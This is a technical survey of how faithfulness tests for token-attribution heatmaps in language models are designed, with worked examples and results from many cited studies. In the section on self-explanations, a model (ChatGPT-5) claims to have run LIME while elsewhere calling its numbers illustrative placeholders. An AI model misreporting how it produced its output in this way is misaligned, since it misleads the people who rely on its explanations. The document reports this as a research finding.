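Researchers still compare models' faithfulness scores without normalising them. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME and KernelSHAP. They found faithfulness often worsened, sometimes while accuracy was stable. But their formulas don't adjust for each model's limits, which removing layers could easily change. Some of the apparent loss of faithfulness may therefore be a change in how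 the models combine evidence.

### Soft removal

Another response to the out-of-distribution problem is to remove only part of each token, with its saliency score determining how much. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, used these soft measures alongside the ordinary ones because removing whole tokens can make the results inaccurate. Soft measures also use the values of all the scores in the map, whereas ordinary ones use only their order.

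In the version that Huang and Chan examine, each score must lie between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of keeping the token. A token with a score of 0.25 keeps its embedding a quarter of the time, and otherwise the software replaces the embedding with zeros. The experimenter measures how far the model's output probabilities move, and compares this with the distance they move when every embedding is zero:

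soft sufficiency = (distance for all zeros − distance after keeping by score) / distance for all zeros

soft comprehensiveness = distance after removing by score / distance for all zeros

Higher is better on both measures. Negative values of soft sufficiency count as zero. If the distance is 0.8 for an all-zero input, 0.3 after keeping tokens by score and 0.6 after removing them by score, soft sufficiency is 0.625 and soft comprehensiveness is 0.75.

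Each random draw in this version still removes some tokens completely, so it is less soft than its name suggests. It also replaces them with zeros, which did much more damage than the mask token in one of Hase and colleagues' comparisons. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

The flaw they set out to fix is that the test keeps more of the text when a map has larger scores. For example, a four-token map might have scores of 0.05, 1.00, 0.25 and 0.20 after division by the maximum. These add up to 1.5, so the test keeps 1.5 tokens on average. Dividing by the sum instead gives 0.03, 0.67, 0.17 and 0.13, and the test keeps 1.0 token on average. The test always keeps "Fantastic", the token with the highest score, under the first scaling but drops it a third of the time under the second. The same explanation therefore gets two different soft scores.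 With scores scaled to a sum of 1, the test would keep one token on average from a text of any length, even one with a thousand tokens.

Huang and Chan found large differences of this kind between real methods. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on long film reviews. The methods include Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a token's internal representation, and their own Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients. The two soft sufficiency columns use different scales.

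| Method | Average number of words kept | Original soft sufficiency | Corrected soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

On the original measure, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, apparently because they kept the most words. After the correction they came last.

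The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target keep rate. For the map divided by its maximum, a target of 0.5 gives α ≈ 0.59, and the scores become 0.17, 1.00, 0.44 and 0.39. These add up to 2, half the number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for keep rates from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

This makes the amount of text equal but does not remove the influence of normalisation. For the same map divided by its sum, α is about 0.41 and the scores become 0.24, 0.85, 0.48 and 0.43. They also add up to 2, but "fantastic" is now missing 15% of the time. A user who compares two methods with the corrected test should still normalise their maps in the same way.

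### Fixed and dynamic attention

Removing tokens also changes how a language model distributes its attention among the rest, so Huang and Chan ran two versions of their test. In the dynamic version, the model recomputes its attention for the altered text, which is closer to measuring what the model would do without the tokens. In the fixed version, the software reuses the attention weights from the original text, so the output changes only because the tokens' content is missing. This is closer to measuring what the tokens contributed to the original calculation.

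In the dynamic version, Grad-ELLM had the best average soft comprehensiveness on both language models, scoring 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral, a model of similar size. No method was clearly best on soft sufficiency. In the fixed version, Grad-ELLM still had the best soft comprehensiveness on Mistral but ranked seventh of nine methods on Llama, where Value Zeroing was best.

Grad-ELLM's lead warrants caution. Its Llama average depends on one of the five datasets, the yes/no questions, where it scored 2.398. Without that dataset, its average is 0.550, below Value Zeroing (0.568) and attention (0.567). A score above 1 is also odd, because it means removing some of the tokens changed the output more than zeroing all of them. The all-zero input may therefore be a poor stand-in for a text with no evidence. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses based on its results on these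 same measures, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

In the dynamic version on Llama, the random control averaged 0.779 for soft comprehensiveness, better than attention and Value Zeroing. Huang and Chan report that most methods beat random scores only at keep rates above about 0.5. They can't tell whether this is because the model needs a lot of context to do the task or because the methods rank their top tokens in the wrong order.

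### Equal colours and unequal effects

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, AOPC and ROAR are ranking tests, so they depend on the order of the token scores but not on their size. Soft tests do depend on size, but only within each text. Neither kind of test checks whether tokens with the same colour in two different sentences have equal effects.

Unit A's normalised maps of "a fantastic performance !" and "a tolerable performance ." had the same colours, although the unit contributed 3.0 logits in the first and 0.03 in the second. If these contributions are the classifier's only evidence, removing "fantastic" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.73, while removing "tolerable" lowers it by only half a percentage point. An experimenter would record both falls, but the test does not compare them with the colours. Both maps get the best possible result because each ranks its tokens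 perfectly.

Normalized AOPC would give both maps a score of 1, hiding the difference completely. That is correct for its purpose of judging each ranking against the best possible one, but it discards the same information as per-sentence normalisation. Soft tests would use the same keep probabilities for both sentences, then divide each result by the effect of zeroing that whole sentence, so most of the difference in size would cancel.

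Edin and colleagues mention a test called sensitivity-n that can catch the problem. It checks whether the scores of a group of tokens add up to the change in output from removing that group. A raw score of 2.0 logits for "fantastic" would pass, and so would 0.02 for "tolerable", but a normalised score of 1.00 would fail for both. The test is too strict for redundant words such as "fantastic" and "superb". If removing either word alone leaves the output unchanged but removing both changes it by 1, each word must score 0 and the two scores must add up to 1, which is impossible for a map with one number per token.

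## Do rewritten inputs make a fairer test?

An experimenter can avoid broken text by replacing a word instead of removing it, as in "It was a decent performance !". The simplest test of this kind swaps one word, compares the heatmap's predicted change in output with the actual change, and repeats this for many pairs of sentences.

### Swapping one word

Suppose a classifier gives "It was a fantastic performance !" a logit of 3.2 for "positive", and the experimenter swaps "fantastic" for "decent". To keep the arithmetic short, let an embedding have only two numbers, 0.5 and −0.2 for "fantastic" and 0.1 and 0.2 for "decent". If the gradients at "fantastic" are 3 and 1, they predict

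change in logit = 3 × (0.1 − 0.5) + 1 × (0.2 + 0.2) = −0.8

The experimenter then runs the model on the new sentence and gets a logit of 2.1, a change of −1.1. The prediction was wrong by 0.3 logits.

A finished heatmap often contains too little information for this test. Gradient times input gives "fantastic" a single score of 1.3, which estimates the effect of replacing the word's embedding with zeros, not with the embedding of "decent". A map can predict the effect of a swap only if its scores are signed, are in the units of the output, and compare each word with its replacement.

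Per-sentence normalisation removes the units. Suppose swapping "fantastic" and "tolerable" for neutral words lowers the logit by 2.0 and 0.02, matching unit A's raw scores in the earlier example. After normalisation both words score 1.00, so the best single conversion rate, 1.01 logits per unit of colour, is wrong by 0.99 logits for each word.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, gave the general formula for such tests:

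infidelity = average of [ I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here, I is what the experimenter subtracts from the input, and Φ is the explanation, which has one weight for each number in the input. In the example, the predicted fall is 0.8 and the observed fall is 1.1, so this pair contributes 0.09 to the average. Multiplying every score in a text by ten affects this squared error but not the correlation between predicted and observed changes, which an earlier measure used.

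Yeh and colleagues also proved that the best explanation depends on which changes the test includes. The gradient is best for tiny changes to one number at a time, leave-one-out is best for setting one feature at a time to zero, and Shapley values are best for a particular mixture of larger removals. A test based on natural swaps is therefore fair to a heatmap only if the heatmap is supposed to predict the effects of natural swaps.

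Some maps pass the test without predicting the change, because the method that produced them has already run the model on the new sentence. For example, if integrated gradients uses the sentence with "decent" as its baseline, only one word differs, so completeness forces that word's score to equal the observed change.

For a language model, the experimenter also has to decide which output to measure. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) uses the difference between the logits of the reference answer and its strongest rival, though it tests predictions about changes inside a model rather than to its input. It fixes both answers before making any change, because otherwise a different answer could become the strongest rival partway through the test.

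The choice of replacement matters too. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) swaps each token for one of its nearest neighbours and checks whether the model's responses change more than they normally vary between runs. This method needs no access to probabilities. But a near neighbour of "fantastic" might be "wonderful", and a small change in the responses after that swap would not show that "fantastic" was unimportant.

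### Predicting whether an answer will change

A cruder version of the test looks only at whether the model's answer will change. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) applied it to 50 questions that compare a property of two things. In one example, a model correctly answered that two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients highlighted "documentary" in the descriptions of both films, which suggests that the model had compared them. But the model still answered "yes" when the researchers replaced one or both words with "romance".

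For each question, Ye and colleagues added up the scores of the words that stated the property. If the total was above a threshold, they predicted that the answer would change. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients were each right 72% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome and 64% for a prediction based on the model's confidence alone. A method that scores pairs of words reached 84%, probably because a comparison depends on how words relate to each other.

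These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same questions. There were also only 50 questions, so the gap between 72% and 64% is four questions. On a larger set of 276 questions, where misleading sentences were added to the text, LIME reached 67.7% and the best method for pairs reached 70.0%.

Ye and colleagues found that reordering the paragraphs often changed the answer too. None of the maps could show this, because they score words and not their positions.

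### Letting another model rewrite the text

Writing replacements by hand is slow. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) used a second language model, called the editor, to write them. They tested maps for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. One was fine-tuned separately for each dataset, and the other was the standard instruction-tuned model.

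The test works as follows:

1. Gemma classifies a text, and an attribution method scores the tokens for the contrast between the chosen label and the runner-up.
2. The software replaces the top 10% of tokens with masks.
3. The editor fills the gaps, with the runner-up label as its instruction.
4. Gemma classifies the new text. If the label has not flipped, the software masks another 10% of the original tokens and tries again, up to 50%.

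The method that needs the fewest masked tokens counts as the most faithful. The researchers trained the editors, two sizes of Pythia and the larger GPT-J, to restore masked texts of a given label.

The rewritten texts were much closer to normal input than masked ones. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as out of distribution if Gemma assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. For the instruction-tuned Gemma on film review sentences, 93.3% to 99.5% of texts with mask tokens were out of distribution, depending on the attribution method, compared with 0.7% to 10.9% of rewritten texts.

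Deleting tokens pushed about 20% of texts out of distribution when the gradient norm chose the tokens, but more than 80% when KernelSHAP or gradient times input chose them. A deletion test could therefore favour some methods simply because their choices damage the text more.

For the fine-tuned Gemma, the check flagged almost nothing as out of distribution, not even text full of masks. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language needed to detect odd text, so the check may have stopped working. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to handle masks.

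The table shows results for the fine-tuned Gemma on film review sentences, with the smaller Pythia as editor. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Attribution method | Average share of tokens masked | Labels flipped | Average share masked when the label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 67.5% | 26% |
| Erasure | 35.5% | 56.5% | 24% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 20% |
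| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 23% |
| Random scores | 44.6% | 22.5% | 26% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 18.5% | 27% |

Erasure here means leaving out one token at a time by setting its embedding to zero. The simplest methods did best, and the two with the strongest theoretical backing did no better than chance.

All three editors produced nearly the same ranking. The gradient norm came first, then erasure, then gradient times input, while KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and random scores took the last three places in varying order. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, the editors' rankings again agreed, but the rankings from masking, deleting and blocking attention had little in common. The editors' agreement is reassuring, though they had the same kind of training and may share faults. For the fine-tuned Gemma, the replacements that took less compute ranked the methods much as the editors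 did, so rewriting made little difference.

The maps were less useful for the instruction-tuned model. On film review sentences with the smaller Pythia, the best method, erasure, needed to mask 40.8% of tokens, compared with 44.8% for random scores. On news articles, no method consistently beat random scores. Some of the news figures look wrong. With GPT-J as editor, random scores flipped 17% of labels. If every failure counts as 50%, the average share masked should be at least 43.2%, but the published figure is 39.2%.

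### Could the settings explain the ranking?

To explain why Gemma predicted one label rather than another, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh subtracted the scores for the runner-up from the scores for the predicted label. For integrated gradients and KernelSHAP only, they first divided each set of scores by its own norm, which put these two methods at a disadvantage.

Dividing each label's scores by their norm before subtracting can change the order of the tokens, because it gives the two sets of scores equal weight even when one set is much smaller. Suppose two words score 4 and 3 for the chosen label, and 0.3 and −0.4 for the runner-up. Subtracting directly gives 3.7 and 3.4, so the first word ranks higher. Dividing by the norms (5 and 0.5) first gives 0.2 and 1.4, so the second word ranks far higher.

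Integrated gradients also ran with only five steps, although 20 to 300 are usual. In the earlier example of a function that rises to 1 and then stays flat, five steps would give a score of 0.8 instead of 1. A transformer is much less smooth, so the error could be larger and could affect some tokens more than others.

Either setting might explain the poor results, but nobody has shown that it does. Rerunning the test with more steps and the same subtraction for every method would check this, but no direct replication seems to exist. A related study, *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025), found LIME and SHAP more faithful than gradients and integrated gradients for a BERT classifier. That contradicts the low rank of KernelSHAP but not that of integrated gradients. *FitCF* used a different model and a different test of faithfulness, so the two rankings need not agree.

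### What the cap and the editor contribute

The average share of tokens masked mostly measures how often the label flipped. Every text whose label never flipped counted as 50%, and with integrated gradients that happened for 81.5% of texts. Among the texts that did flip, all the methods needed to mask between 20% and 27% of tokens, and gradient times input needed the fewest. These figures aren't a fair ranking either, because a method that flips more texts probably flips more of the difficult ones. Without the 50% cap, the gap between the gradient norm and integrated gradients might have been larger or smaller, and the published averages aren't enough to tell which.

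The test also measures where an editor's new words can change the label, even if the model did not rely on the words they replace. Suppose a map wrongly highlights "a" in "It was a fantastic performance !". The editor could replace it with "no", and "It was no fantastic performance !" might well flip the label. The map would pass even though "a" did not affect the original prediction. Conversely, if a classifier relies on exclamation marks, a faithful map highlights the one in this review. But negative reviews contain exclamation marks too, so the editor might put it back, and the map would fail.

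A stronger editor can hide differences between maps. When tokens in full film reviews were selected using random scores, GPT-J flipped 55.5% of the instruction-tuned Gemma's labels and the Pythia models flipped about 30%. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B important words and worked examples and asked it to rewrite film review sentences. It flipped at least 99.8% of its own labels, whichever of four attribution methods was used to choose the words. The words came from maps of BERT, not Llama, so a high flip rate doesn't require a map of the model whose labels are being flipped. *iFlip* (2026), a later method that uses attribution scores to rewrite texts, includes runs with random words and with the lowest-scoring words, which makes it easier to see what the map contributes.

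Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification, and they acknowledge that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the model's behaviour and that rewriting long texts is resource-intensive.

### When deletion and replacement disagree

Replacing tokens with natural text instead of deleting them can reverse a heatmap's test result. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the heatmap's top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with pieces of other texts from the same dataset. They then counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random tokens did under the same treatment.

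When Llama 3.2 judged how two sentences relate, attention beat random tokens 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. Gradients stayed between 83% and 84% with both. The choice of test would therefore have determined whether attention looked better than gradients or worse than chance.

Such large gaps were rare. Across 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, the median gap for attention was 1.7 percentage points. On full film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher figure, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review does more damage than replacing it with other text.

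Replacing words also biases the test, because the new words carry meaning. If the words around "gorgeous" and "seductive" become "slow" and "familiar", the model may lower its rating because of the new words. Basu and Chakraborty filtered out words that gave away the label, but accept that some evidence remains. They recommend running both tests and trusting a map more when the results agree. That seems sensible, since the two tests distort the text in different ways.

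### Checking explanations that models write themselves

A user can also get a heatmap by asking a chatbot to score the words in its prompt. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues compared such explanations with computed ones in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026). They tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets for entity matching, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing.

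Each explanation scored words in the input and suggested a change that would reverse the answer. Given records for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, for example, the model might correctly answer that they don't match, give "D850" a score of 0.8, and suggest changing "D850" to "D750". The researchers could then make that change and ask the model again using the counterfactual input.

When suggestions changed whole fields, such as the camera's name, those from the models reversed the answer 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for computed ones. The 100% results came from a method that copies values from another record until the answer changes, so they are not surprising.

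The scores and the suggested changes often didn't match. Only 0% to 5% of the individual words a model suggested changing were among those it had scored highest. For whole fields, the overlap ranged from 1% to 45%, depending on the model and the prompt. This is strong evidence that at least one part of the explanation is often wrong, but it doesn't show which. The paper's text contradicts its table about which model was the most consistent.

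Teofili and colleagues report a separate "faithfulness" result, which measures how well the model still performs after the highest-scoring features are removed. Lower is better, and the models' own scores got 0.13 to 0.32, while computed scores stayed below 0.1. The out-of-distribution objection applies here too, because the test removes features.

The researchers also asked the models how they had produced the scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, which requires many altered copies of the input, but several of its answers described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

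Other studies of self-explanations report mixed results. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* reports that models asked for a counterfactual usually change the input far more than necessary, and that when asked for the smallest change that works, they usually change too little to reverse the prediction. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that observers were consistently better at predicting a model's behaviour on related inputs after reading its explanations. An explanation can help people predict behaviour even if its scores for individual words are unreliable.

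## How heatmaps do when the right answer is known

Researchers can test a heatmap directly by building a case in which particular tokens must determine the output, then checking whether the map highlights them. They have done this by planting cues in training data and facts in long prompts. They have also trained classifiers on random labels, where no token should stand out. Deleting or rewriting words is a less direct test, because the experimenter has to infer from the model's response which tokens mattered.

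### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in three datasets: film review sentences, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" that did not appear in the original texts. For the simplest cue, they copied a random text, inserted one of these tokens at a random position and set the label to match the token, regardless of the text's meaning. "It was a #0 fantastic performance !" would therefore be labelled negative. These examples made each dataset 20% larger.

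Two other cues each needed a pair of tokens. In one, "#0" or "#1" set the label only if a third special token was also present. In the other, "#0" and "#1" both appeared, and whichever came first set the label. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens from these pairs into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so a model that relied on one token alone would make mistakes in training.

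They then verified that the models had learned the cues. Given new texts that all contained a cue, BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, labelled at least 99.7% of them correctly. Models trained only on the original data were right on 50% of the same texts, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts could predict the label.

The table shows precision, the share of the cue's tokens that a map ranked first (for a single token) or in the top two (for a pair). The figures are averages over the three datasets, calculated from the published results. Integrated gradients used a mask or unknown-word token as its baseline, and LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

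| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

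The gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT but found only about half of the paired tokens on the LSTM. It often ranked one token of the pair at the top and the other far down. For the token-in-context cue in Wikipedia comments, a reader would have to go through 26 tokens on average to find both. Gradient times input was far better on the LSTM than on BERT.

Small settings that aren't visible in a finished heatmap mattered as much as the choice of method. For single tokens in short reviews, averaging the entries of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length reduced precision from 0.99 to 0.41. For ordered pairs in the same reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a mask baseline and 0.14 with a padding baseline.

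Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm to BERT users who want to know whether a simple combination of tokens determines the label. Their results come from a single training run. They may not carry over to newer models, because the gradient norm also came first on BERT in Arras and colleagues' verb test but did poorly on Llama.

### Cues closer to ordinary text

An invented token that decides the label is easy for a heatmap to find. The evidence in a normal review is spread over many words, and a model may rely only a little on each. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, came closer to normal reviews by using actors' names. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name was associated with positive reviews and another's with negative ones. Only 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, but accuracy on positive reviews fell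 from 84% to 54% when the researchers replaced the original actor with the "negative" one.

The researchers tested the maps by putting the negative actor's name into 1,000 positive reviews, then replacing it with a random name of the same length and gender. A good method should give the negative actor's name higher scores than the random name. LIME and the researchers' own method, which traces the output of selected attention heads back to tokens, separated the two sets of names better than integrated gradients did. Both names occupy the same place, so a method's general tendency to highlight names or certain positions should mostly cancel out.

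Unlike the precision figures above, this test compares the size of scores across reviews, so per-sentence normalisation could change the result.

Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their method can mislead when a model processes a whole sentence properly. The model may combine the information for its prediction at the final full stop, which would then score highly even though the punctuation itself was unimportant.

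In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used only natural words. They wrote male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from plot summaries, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt", and fine-tuned BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the gendered words differ, so a map should highlight those words. Training BERT's embeddings as well as its final layer raised the share of the score on gendered words, although accuracy rose only from 98.7% to 99.8%.

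This result is hard to interpret because the known answer describes the data, not the model. BERT may have learned in pre-training to associate "kitchen" with women and may still use that association. A map that highlighted "kitchen" would then be faithful but would score lower. Wilming and colleagues attribute part of the low scores to bias from pre-training, so we can't tell from a low score whether the map or the model is at fault.

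The same objection applies to planted cues in general. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on pictures with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The classifier reached 100% accuracy but ignored the central objects. They therefore set a network's weights by hand, so that they knew exactly what it computed. A method that fails on such a network is unreliable, but one that passes may still fail on a trained network. The paired cues in Bastings and colleagues' study largely avoid the objection, because neither token is enough alone.

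### A fact hidden in a long prompt

Trained language models need no planted training data if the prompt itself contains the only source of the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, a 2025 conference paper, built prompts from four parts:

1. Instructions for the model.
2. A long stretch of unrelated text, such as an essay about a weekend on an island.
3. One sentence somewhere inside that text: "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'."
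4. A question at the end that asks for the password.

They checked that the model answered "Yin", then mapped that answer with seven methods. These were the gradient norm, gradient times input, AtMan, AT2, attention rollout (which multiplies attention weights through the layers), TokenSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from samples) and TDD (which reads the model's intermediate vectors as word predictions). After scaling each map to sum to 1, they calculated

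hit ratio = score on the instructions, the secret sentence and the question / total score

Zhang and colleagues report that over half of the score fell on irrelevant text even in the shortest prompts, which they give as 100 tokens long in one place and 500 in another. At 10,000 tokens, every existing method put more than 90% of its score on irrelevant text, which they describe as a steep collapse in accuracy.

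Much of the collapse comes from scaling the scores to sum to 1, which shrinks the relevant share as a text grows. The published results include a map that gives every token an equal score, which makes it possible to correct for this. If H is a method's hit ratio and U is the hit ratio of equal scores, then

contrast = (H / U) ÷ [ (1 − H) / (1 − U) ]

This is the average score of a relevant token divided by the average score of an irrelevant one. The table gives this ratio for the Mistral 7B results. The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method, attention bias optimisation.

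| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Contrast, 1,000 tokens | Contrast, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
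| Attention bias optimisation | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

Every contrast rose even though every hit ratio fell. AT2 gave a relevant token 3.3 times the score of an irrelevant one in the short prompt and 8.2 times in the long one, so by this measure it became better at telling them apart. The same calculation gives the same pattern for the other model tested at 10,000 tokens. For Llama 2, the contrast of all the existing methods fell between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, so they did get somewhat worse close to the longest text that Llama 2 can handle.

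The two gradient methods still had low contrasts at every length. On a 10,000-token map, most of the total colour still falls on irrelevant text.

### What the hit ratio rewards

The hit ratio depends on length and also on how concentrated a map's scores are. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 and 100 irrelevant tokens score 1 each. The hit ratio is 10/110, or 9%. Squaring every score raises it to 100/200, or 50%, without changing the ranking of the tokens.

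The location of the question matters too. A map that put its whole score on the colon at the end of the prompt would get a perfect hit ratio even though it missed the password. Reporting how highly each map ranked "Yin" would avoid all these problems, but the published tables don't include these rankings.

The study's closest equivalent to a ranking test uses ordinary questions about long documents. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens first and checked whether the model could still answer. With 90% of the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B got 65.1% of the questions right when attention bias optimisation scored the tokens, 56.0% with AT2 and 41.0% with the gradient norm, compared with 3.6% when all tokens had equal scores. The gradient norm thus ranked useful tokens far better than expected from its hit ratios, although those came from different models and texts.

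Zhang and colleagues also assume that the irrelevant text has no effect on the answer. They could have tested this by deleting the text and recording the probability of "Yin". If the probability rose from 0.80 to 0.95, the text had been making the answer less likely, and a faithful map should give it some negative score. Much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the". This may be a fault of the methods, but if models gather information at such tokens, as Eshuijs and colleagues suggest, some of the score may belong there.

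In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with two short passages, one from a story and one containing the answer to a science question. They scaled the scores to total 1, then subtracted the story's score from the science passage's. The result can't exceed 1, yet they report values of up to 5.10 for their own method. The figures therefore don't match the stated definition and are weak evidence about which method is best.

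### Attention bias optimisation

Zhang and colleagues developed their method from an experiment in which one prompt contained three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model initially gave the highest probability to "Yin". The researchers then added a constant to the attention scores of the second sentence's tokens. As they increased it, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to 40%, and "Vin" became the model's answer.

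Attention bias optimisation searches for such constants automatically. It gives each token i a bias αᵢ, which it adds to the token's attention score in every head and layer before the softmax. Adding α multiplies a token's attention weight by e^α relative to the other tokens, so a bias of 0.69 doubles it. The software then adjusts all the biases together to minimise

−log p(answer | prompt, α) + λ × Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

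The first term rewards biases that make the answer more likely. The second term penalises large biases by summing them after the function σ maps each one to the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The biases learned after 50 to 200 steps are the attribution scores.

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 10% to 30% over existing methods. In their table for one-token answers, the lead over the best alternative in each setting ranges from 7.5 to 24.9 percentage points. Some of this lead probably comes from the penalty, which favours concentrated maps and hence high hit ratios. But concentration can't explain the lead after removing 90% of the tokens, because that test uses only how the map ranks the tokens. The method still put over half of its score on irrelevant text in the 1,000-token prompts.

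The scores show which tokens would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more, but these may not be the tokens that produced it. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong, apparently by overlooking a word such as "remaining". Raising the model's attention to hand-picked words corrected 45 of the answers. In these cases, boosting the words had a large effect because the model had made too little use of them before.

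The formula also gives the optimisation no natural stopping point, because lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the attention weights. The scores must therefore depend partly on the starting values and the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs.

### Random labels

If the labels are random, a classifier has nothing to learn, so its heatmaps should not consistently highlight particular tokens. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and a third shuffled different punctuation marks. The classifiers performed at chance, as expected.

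The researchers recorded which token each of six attribution methods scored highest in each of 1,000 test sequences. They repeated this for ten training runs and measured how far the results were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (the maximum distance).

The top tokens clustered by position and by type. On full stops and commas, plain gradients for ModernBERT strongly favoured the first position, with a distance for position of 0.66, compared with only 0.07 for LIME. On the shuffled punctuation marks, the distance for token type was 0.56 for plain gradients on ModernBERT and 0.18 for integrated gradients.

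### Does the bias come from the method or the model?

At least some of the bias comes from the methods, since the gap between 0.66 and 0.07 shows that their biases differ on the same classifiers. The model contributes too. ModernBERT's maps had less position bias than BERT's on two datasets and about the same on the third, while BERT's had less bias towards particular token types on all three. The biases also changed between training runs that differed only in random seed. Kamp and colleagues therefore describe the bias as a product of the method, the model type and the seed.

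They suspect that methods with unusual maps are less reliable, because the method that differed most from the others in position was also the least even in all six combinations of model and dataset. This is almost inevitable when most of the other methods are fairly even, and it does not prove the unusual method wrong. A classifier that performs at chance still computes an output, which may really depend more on the first token than on the others. Changing the token at each position in turn and recording the output would settle the question.

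In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) interpret similar patterns as a property of the model. They moved a ten-word window along texts, so that each word appeared in every position, and scored the words at each layer of four language models with a method related to integrated gradients. Recent words scored highest, especially in deeper layers. This effect was stronger for words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns and verbs. Scores varied with position in almost the same way across texts, with correlations above 0.99, even when the researchers shuffled the words.

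Rahimi and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the patterns do not depend on the method. However, they used only one method, and a method with a fixed bias towards recent positions would also produce the same profile for every text. Part of the pattern is certainly real. In the final layer, almost all the score falls on the last word because the model predicts the next word from the vector at that position. For the earlier layers, comparing several methods, as Kamp and colleagues did, would help to show whether the pattern comes from the model or the method.

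Kamp and colleagues also checked whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency could detect the biased maps. On the shuffled punctuation marks, both measures were close to zero for every method (−0.07 to 0.01), so plain gradients looked no worse than the rest. The researchers conclude that these measures can't reveal biased maps when the model has failed to learn its task.

Their measurement may explain some of this. They write that they recorded the change in the probability of the true label, but the true label was random. Suppose removing the top token always lowered the probability of class 1 by 0.1. This would count as a fall of 0.1 in the half of the texts with label 1 and a rise of 0.1 in the other half, so the average change would be zero even though the token mattered every time. Measuring the change for the predicted class, as DeYoung and colleagues did, would avoid this cancellation.
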